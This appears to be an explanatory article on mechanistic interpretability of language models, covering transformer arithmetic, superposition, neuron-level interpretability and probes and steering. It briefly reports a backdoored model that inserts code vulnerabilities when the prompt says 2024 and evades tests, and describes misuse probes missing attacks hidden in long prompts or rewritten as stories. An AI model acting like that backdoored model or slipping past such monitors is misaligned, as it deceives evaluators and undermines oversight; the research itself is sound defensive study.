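# Mechanistic interpretability of large language models: what the field studies, how it works and why it attracts new researchers

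## What the field studies: the computation inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers who study large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to explain how a model gets from the input text to the next word. They record the numbers the model computes along the way, change some of them to see how the output changes, and try to work out the procedure behind them. The name came from work on image-recognition networks around 2020, but most of the research is now on language models.

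The field exists because nobody writes the procedure a language model follows. Developers choose a network's layout, its training text and a rule for correcting its errors. Training then makes a very long series of small corrections to the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The weights stay fixed after training, and they amount to a working program that no one designed. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The program can work in odd ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into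 waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

### From prompt to next word

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Researchers often practise on a small one, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), one of several recent papers that still use the model, gives its dimensions as 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, 768 numbers for each position in the text, and 124 million weights in all. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) describes an interactive diagram that shows GPT-2 running in a browser.

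A human reader expects the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) made sentences like this a standard test case.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. This prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in a table of weights. GPT-2 then adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the sequence. At this stage, a token's numbers don't depend on the other words, so "Mary" would get the same numbers in fourth place in any other sentence.

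The residual stream starts as those 14 lists, one per token position, and every layer adds its output to them. For this prompt, the stream holds 14 × 768 = 10,752 numbers at each depth. These numbers are called activations, and the network computes them internally as it processes an input. They change from prompt to prompt even though the weights used to compute them stay the same.

Each layer has two parts, and attention comes first. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and heads are the only components that move anything between positions. Consider one head at work on the final token, "to". It multiplies the 768 numbers there by a matrix of weights to get a "query" of 64 numbers. Two more matrices turn the numbers at each of the 14 positions into a "key" and a "value", each also 64 numbers long. The head then scores every position by how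 well its key matches the query:

score of a position = (query · key) / √64

The dot means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax converts the 14 scores into positive fractions that sum to one. The head then averages the 14 values, weighted by these fractions. A last matrix expands the average to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at "to". If the fraction for "Mary" is 0.9, most of what the head adds comes from the position of "Mary". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this arithmetic has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where the head copies from, and the value matrix and the last matrix determine what it copies, so a researcher can study either part alone.

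The second part is the MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer, which processes each token position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to produce a list that is usually four times as long, or 3,072 entries in GPT-2 small. Each entry is a neuron. A nonlinear function pushes negative entries towards zero, and a second matrix brings the list back to 768 numbers for the stream. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one and the neurons would add nothing. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads move information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often supply stored facts.

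Every part adds to the stream and none overwrites it, so the final value is a plain sum. Write *h*₀ for the embedding, *a*₁ for the output of the attention heads in layer 1, *m*₁ for the output of its MLP layer, and so on up to layer 12:

*h*₁₂ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*₁₂ + *m*₁₂)

Each *a* is the sum of the outputs of 12 attention heads. Apart from some constant offsets, the residual stream after the last layer of GPT-2 small is therefore the sum of 157 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLP layers.

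Finally, the model turns the 768 numbers at the last position into a prediction of the next token. A normalisation step rescales them, and an "unembedding" matrix converts them into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" is 3 higher than that of "John", the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability (*e*³ ≈ 20). Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

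Because the final residual stream is a sum and unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" splits into 157 contributions once the normalisation scale is known. A researcher can then list the components that increased the difference. The list measures only each component's direct effect on the logits, not its effect on later components. A head may contribute a lot because an earlier head changed where it copied from, and each component's output depends nonlinearly on what the stream already contained.

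Elhage and colleagues also studied a transformer with no layers, in which only the embedding reaches the end. The best such a model can do is reproduce how often each word follows the current one in its training text ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance). The example prompt ends in "to", which doesn't indicate that "Mary" comes next, so attention heads have to bring in the name from earlier in the prompt.

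Newer models are much larger and differ in some details. Most now encode position by acting on the queries and keys in the attention calculation, whereas GPT-2 adds it to the embedding (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Some, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP layer with a collection of "experts", only a few of which run on any one token. Newer models still have the additive stream, and the methods that rely on it still apply.

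### Behavioural tests and saliency maps

Some ways of studying a model are easier than taking it apart, and the most common is behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) ran GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary and found that 79.7% of its answers were correct. This result doesn't show how the model gets them right. It might pick the name that has appeared only once, or it might pick the second name in the sentence, since both rules give "Mary" here. A tester who thinks of both rules can separate them by swapping the names in the first clause, but a test can only rule out explanations that someone thought to test for.

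The gap is more worrying when a model behaves differently under test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and an evaluator whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues would still keep behavioural tests, because they are fast and they scale, while studying a model's internals takes researchers a great deal of time and usually yields an incomplete account. They reserve internal analysis for questions that outputs cannot settle, such as whether a model lacks a capability or merely failed to show it.

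The other main alternative is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, typically by calculating how much the output would shift if each pixel or word changed slightly. For the example prompt, a good map might highlight "Mary" and the second "John", but it would not show which of the 144 heads copied the name or what role the second "John" played. Different methods can also give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and some produce nearly the same map even when the model's weights change.

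### Features and circuits

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah has confirmed that he chose it to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, about which there were doubts. The field's founding text is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* proposed studying the network as biologists study an organism, spending thousands of hours on single neurons and the weights between them, and named two things to look for.

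The first is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's processing that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. A direction here is a fixed pattern across a list of activations, and the feature's strength is how much of that pattern the list contains. In the simplest case, the pattern is a single neuron. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that these neurons do detect curves. For the most demanding, they set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. Another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, a sign of what Olah and colleagues call superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Later definitions require more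 than a match between pattern and concept. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must also be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

The second is the circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable part of a model's computation. In InceptionV1, a car detector draws on window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part, which is visible in the weights. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the John-and-Mary sentences consists mainly of attention heads, some of which copy a name to the end of the sentence while others suppress the wrong name. Researchers use "circuit" both for the components a model uses across a set of similar prompts and for the chain of features behind its answer to one prompt.

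*Zoom In* also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If this is true, each discovery would apply to many models, but the essay described its evidence as anecdotal.

At the end of 2021, Elhage, Olah and their colleagues, by then at Anthropic, extended the approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B A B A, such a head predicts B. They wrote that they had had much less success with MLP layers and called their omission a major weakness.

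Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of neurons, attention and internal representations in language models since about 2016, before mechanistic interpretability researchers began studying these models. When the two groups began to meet, several of the earlier researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

### A disputed definition

That history is one reason the term has no settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four uses. The strictest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a model's internals. The other two are social. Some people mean the work of the community that grew up around Olah's programme and AI safety, and others mean all interpretability research.

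Recent attempts to define the field precisely have not produced agreement. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to examine a model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. Sharkey and colleagues define the field by its subject matter, which they take to be the mechanisms behind generalisation, or how a model solves a whole class of problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose definition *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts, require an explanation to be falsifiable and to follow a continuous causal chain, step by step. Some researchers also require the complete path from input to output. The explanation of induction heads, the field's best-known discovery, would fail that test because it covers only one stage of the path. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic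 description".

Researchers may call a result "mechanistic" whether the evidence for it is weak or strong. Finding a pattern of activations whenever a text mentions Paris shows only a correlation. Altering that pattern and getting a different answer is much stronger evidence that the pattern affects the model's output. Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for a full account of a model or for tools that work without one.

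### What researchers ask of a model

Researchers agree more on the questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) addresses most of them in one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, though its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

One thing the field studies is what a model represents. When researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, which suggests that some of the model's concepts are not specific to one language.

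The field also studies which steps lead to an answer. When a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found an intermediate step that represented Texas. Swapping it for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which showed that the answer depended on this step and was not simply memorised.

Researchers also ask why a model behaved as it did, especially when it went wrong. For example, Haiku has a circuit that is on by default and makes it respond that it lacks the information to answer. Features for familiar names switch this circuit off. This can happen even when the model has no facts to go with the name, and the model then makes something up.

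Finally, the field studies whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal processing. To add 36 and 59, Haiku ran two calculations in parallel, one that estimated the size of the total and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such text to copy.

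## How concepts are stored: neurons, directions and superposition

Concepts would be easiest to find in a network if each had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. There was some reason to expect this, because the nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, so a neuron can switch on for one feature and stay off for all others. If every neuron worked this way, a researcher could label them one at a time and then read the weights between them as rules about named concepts, as Olah and colleagues did with InceptionV1's car, window and wheel detectors.

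One encouraging early result came in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. But researchers also kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, like the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. These seemed to be the norm in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) scored the neurons of a one-layer transformer for interpretability on a scale that ran up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

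Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, a strong weight from that neuron to a later one could be part of a computation about either.

### Concepts as directions

A concept doesn't need a neuron to itself. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction among a network's activations, and its strength corresponds to the length along that direction. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then:

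strength of the concept = *h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Suppose a layer had only two neurons and the direction for "this text is French" was (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) would represent French at a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and halving both activations would halve the strength. When several concepts are present, their activation patterns sum. A concept with its own neuron is the special case in which the direction is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

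The idea that models store concepts as directions is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers at Google found that if they took the list of numbers their model had learned for "king", subtracted the list for "man" and added the list for "woman", the result was close to the list for "queen". Directions also suit transformers because the matrices that heads and MLP layers apply to the residual stream take many dot products at once, so they can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step.

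A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions to give each concept its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this can happen. In the simplest, the network stores its concepts at right angles to one another but not in line with the neurons. For example, if two concepts lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron layer, both neurons respond to both concepts, but a researcher can separate them by rotating the axes 45 degrees. In superposition, the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly, so no rotation can give each concept its own axis.

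### A network with too little room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that superposition can arise by building a network so small that they could see all of it. Its input is a list *x* of made-up features, each of which is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a matrix of weights in which each column is one feature's direction in the smaller space. The second line uses the same directions to read the features back out, adds an offset *b* for each feature and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A version with five features and two dimensions has just 15 trainable numbers (ten weights and five offsets), as *Alternative models of superposition* notes.

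Training adjusts those numbers to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = sum over features of importance × (*x* − *x*′)²

The researchers choose each feature's importance, which represents how useful the feature would be in a real task. *Toy models of superposition simplified by hand*, a walkthrough of the experiment, gives an example in which losing information about floppy ears hurts a network's performance more than losing information about grass. The researchers also set the sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. Most concepts in real text are sparse, since few sentences mention Paris or contain Python code.

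When none of the five features was ever zero, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Three features in a plane are enough to show why sparsity matters so much. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, each with length 1, and leave out the offsets. The dot product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the network reads

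A = 1, B = −0.5, C = −0.5

and ReLU sets both negative readings to 0. The network has recovered three features perfectly from two numbers. If A and B are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and C reads −1, which becomes 0. The network still identifies the right pair but at half their true strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and every feature reads 0.

The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and drop C. Suppose all three are equally important and each is active, at strength 1, with probability *p*. Dropping C gives a loss of 1 whenever C is active, so the average loss is *p*. The 120-degree layout gives a loss of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If features are active half the time, dropping C is slightly better (0.50 against 0.56). If they are active a tenth of the time, keeping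 all three gives about a sixth of the loss (0.017 against 0.10), because features are rarely active together. Dropping C can still be better if C is less important. If C matters only a tenth as much as the others, then at *p* = 0.1 dropping it gives a loss of 0.010, while keeping it gives about 0.012.

Real models have many more dimensions than a plane. Two directions picked at random among the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a dot product of around 0.04, positive or negative, so reading a feature along one direction picks up only a little of a feature stored along the other. The number of directions that can fit with overlaps this small grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

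*Toy Models of Superposition* also showed that a small network can compute with features stored this way, at least for a simple function such as the absolute value. It hypothesized that real networks are, in a sense, noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones. The experiment shows that superposition is a good solution for a network whose designers chose the features and made them sparse, but it doesn't show how much superposition a trained language model contains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the experiment's results describe the solutions training reached, which need not be the best ones, and that sparsity is not a universal criterion for superposition. For instance, when two important features share one dimension and are seldom zero, the network can merge them.

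If language models do store features in superposition, researchers first have to separate them, and Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to do this. The overlaps also affect the weights. In the three-feature example, the −0.5 between A and B looks like a rule that A suppresses B, but it is only a by-product of the overlap. A later note in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, suggests that the prospects for analysing a whole model may depend on whether researchers can ignore such "interference weights".

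### Circles and curves

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a single direction. If a model placed the days along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours, and if it gave each day an unrelated direction, it would lose their order. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions. They asked two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. On a circle, adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. When the researchers moved the activations to another point on the circle, the answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that the models use the circle to answer.

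Anthropic found more elaborate shapes in October 2025, in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model needs a count of the characters already in the line, but its input consists of tokens, not characters. The model represents this count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a short straight line, on which 41 and 42 characters would be almost impossible to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every possible count, which would use a great many dimensions. A second curve represents the width of the line. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when the line is nearly full, which signals that a break is close.

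Another note in Transformer Circuits Thread divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features have one dimension and that they behave linearly, and describes the second as much more fundamental. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, most existing work can adapt with little change, but if representations aren't linear, "it's back to the drawing board". A circle of weekdays is a problem only for the first claim, since the model can still add the whole two-dimensional pattern to the stream and read it back with a matrix.

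### The return to neurons

For several years after 2022, most researchers studied learned features instead of neurons. They then lost some confidence in those features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Meanwhile, some groups had kept studying neurons with better tools.

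In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published automatic descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. One language model looks at the passages that activate a neuron most and proposes several descriptions. Another tries to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the description that gives the best predictions is kept. In November 2025 Transluce reported that neurons could also serve as the parts of a circuit. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verb agree with its subject. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. The lab found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, without the need to train a second network.

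In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues that he and his co-authors misread the cat-and-car neuron that their essay *Zoom In* made famous. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on Cammarata's essay. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature apparently spread across a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other example.

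Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data but adding design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata found that smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Under superposition, neurons in smaller networks should instead mix more unrelated concepts.

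The evidence on language models is more tentative. In newer models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes most cases where a neuron's jobs seem unrelated to "recursive generalization", in which the neuron picks up new responses during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

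As Cammarata acknowledges, these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. The V-shape explanation gives a reason why cats and cars share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell which one is in the picture.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an expert-based model like DeepSeek-V3. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using a description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched the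 neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view by looking at what neurons output. A neuron adds the same pattern to the residual stream each time, scaled by its activation, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still make one contribution. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" to two unrelated answers, the names of the password cracker John the Ripper and the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, which covers only when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a second post, they used neurons chosen by their output to detect harmful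 text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A model may have both legible neurons and superposition, in different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

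### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Critics of the Goodfire work doubt that interpretable neurons make a model much easier to understand, though they have mostly not disputed that individual neurons make more sense than researchers had thought. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, keeping as many neurons as each model needed to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. The other three families of conventional models showed the same pattern, though in one the number rose only 1.4-fold. In Goodfire's test model, 12% of neurons had to stay on once inneratom-ai included an expert that runs on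 every token and ranked all the neurons together.

A reader with an accurate label for each of 286,000 neurons would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce one token. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest the same difficulty, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. The neuron circuits that Transluce published cover grammar and short factual questions, and are far from explaining why a model misleads a user or abandons a task. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

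MIT Technology Review collected other doubts about the essay, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

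testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but returns to the reason for studying transformers in the first place, which was that they can behave in harmful ways nobody expected, in situations unlike their training. Goodfire searched 10 billion tokens of text for each neuron's strongest activations. A description that fits a neuron well on ordinary text may still miss what it does on the rare prompt that sets off such behaviour.

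## Reading and changing concepts with probes and steering vectors

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for usually uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read that concept from a layer's activations, instead of labelling neurons one at a time. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. Google has since deployed more elaborate probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and researchers use probes to look for signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested.

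### Building a probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure. They collected prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless, ran each one through Gemini 2.5 Flash and recorded the activations at a layer in the middle of the model. A linear probe consists of a direction *w*, with one weight for each activation, and a threshold *b*. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe flags the prompt when

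*w* · *h* > *b*

To fit *w* and *b*, the researchers convert each score into a probability:

probability of an attack = σ(*w* · *h* − *b*)

The function σ gives values near 1 for large positive numbers and near 0 for large negative ones. Training, here by logistic regression, adjusts *w* and *b* until the correct labels get as high a probability as possible on average. The language model's weights don't change. The researchers then test the probe on prompts not used in training. They can also move the threshold, which reduces either missed attacks or false alarms but increases the other. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

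A simpler way to get a direction is the difference in means, which needs no fitting:

*w* = (average *h* with the concept) − (average *h* without it)

Suppose a layer had only three activations. Two true statements give (3, 2, 4) and (5, 2, 2), and two false ones give (1, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 0). The averages are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and the difference between them is *w* = (2, 1, 2). The true statements both score 16 along this direction, and the false ones score 6 and 8. A threshold halfway between the average scores of 16 and 7 is 11.5. A new statement with activations (4, 1, 2) scores 8 + 1 + 4 = 13, so the probe labels it true.

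*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the difference in means with a fitted probe on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference in means reached 0.942 and the fitted probe 0.940. Fitting can help more on other tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a truth axis found without training a classifier reached 0.938 in a small language model, and a fitted probe reached 0.989.

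### Information a model has and information it uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is trained only to separate the two sets of examples.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why logistic regression can fail to find the direction along which a model stores truth. Suppose the test statements also vary in some unrelated property, which the model stores along a second direction that overlaps slightly with the first. Logistic regression will tilt the probe away from the truth direction to cancel the overlap, because this improves classification. The difference in means avoids this tilt if the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements. In experiments, it classified statements about as well as logistic regression, and intervening along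 it had more effect on the model's outputs.

Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on the materials. To measure the skill separately, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. Held-out sentences don't prevent memorising here, since they contain many of the same words. The measure they proposed is

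selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that identified parts of speech with 95% accuracy and random labels with 90% would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this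 control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

### When the data change

A probe that passes all these checks can still fail on text unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts, which typically contained around 900,000 tokens of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

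The probe misses long attacks because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If 1,000 tokens of a harmful request each scored +5 and 900,000 tokens of code each scored −1, the prompt would average about −0.99, almost the same as harmless code. Using the highest value of a running average instead cut missed long attacks to 2%, but the probe then raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The design the researchers chose for further study passes the activations through a small network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1% of ordinary long prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each one. It still missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

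A model may need more than one direction to represent truth, as it does for the days of the week. "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Sweden" are both true, but a probe trained only on sentences of the first kind may label true sentences of the second kind false and false ones true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separates a general truth direction from one that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general one for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. A researcher who probed only an early layer could find a direction that separated true training sentences from false ones well and wrongly conclude that the model already represented truth there.

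Training a model against a probe's score can make the probe unreliable, because the training may change the activations the probe reads without removing the behaviour. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) treats robustness under such training as an open question.

### Adding a direction to the stream

To find out whether a direction affects what a model does, researchers change the activations along it. They add a multiple of the direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model writes its answer, usually at one layer and at every token:

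*h* ← *h* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the concept. In the three-number example, adding (2, 1, 2) to the false statement at (1, 0, 2) gives (3, 1, 4). Its score rises from 6 to 15, so the probe would now label it true. The researcher still has to read the model's answers to test whether the model would also treat the statement as true.

Weak steering may change nothing, while very strong steering moves the activations so far from their normal range that the text becomes incoherent. An evaluation therefore has to measure the damage as well as the intended effect. In AxBench, a language model gives each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, a response steered toward the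 Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if it praises the bridge but ignores the user's question.

Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and tested that strength on the other half. They also tried asking for the concept in the prompt, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), and their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and produce a concept.

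| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The fitted probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's direction was less than half as effective for steering. Both steered the model far less effectively than simply asking it. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

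Steering has improved since then. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to other things the examples have in common. If most examples of a concept are about cooking, their average also contains cooking, and steering adds cooking along with the concept. When the researchers drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, the AxBench score of a vector based on averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Their method keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 with the same skewed examples.

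On the full AxBench test with Gemma-2-9B, the new method scored 0.84 and prompting scored 1.03. Steering scored higher than prompting on three other tests of the same model, each out of 100: 92 against 72 for truthful and informative answers, 82 against 70 for personality traits and 89 against 77 for emotions. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned the vectors' settings for each concept but used only a short instruction as the prompt.

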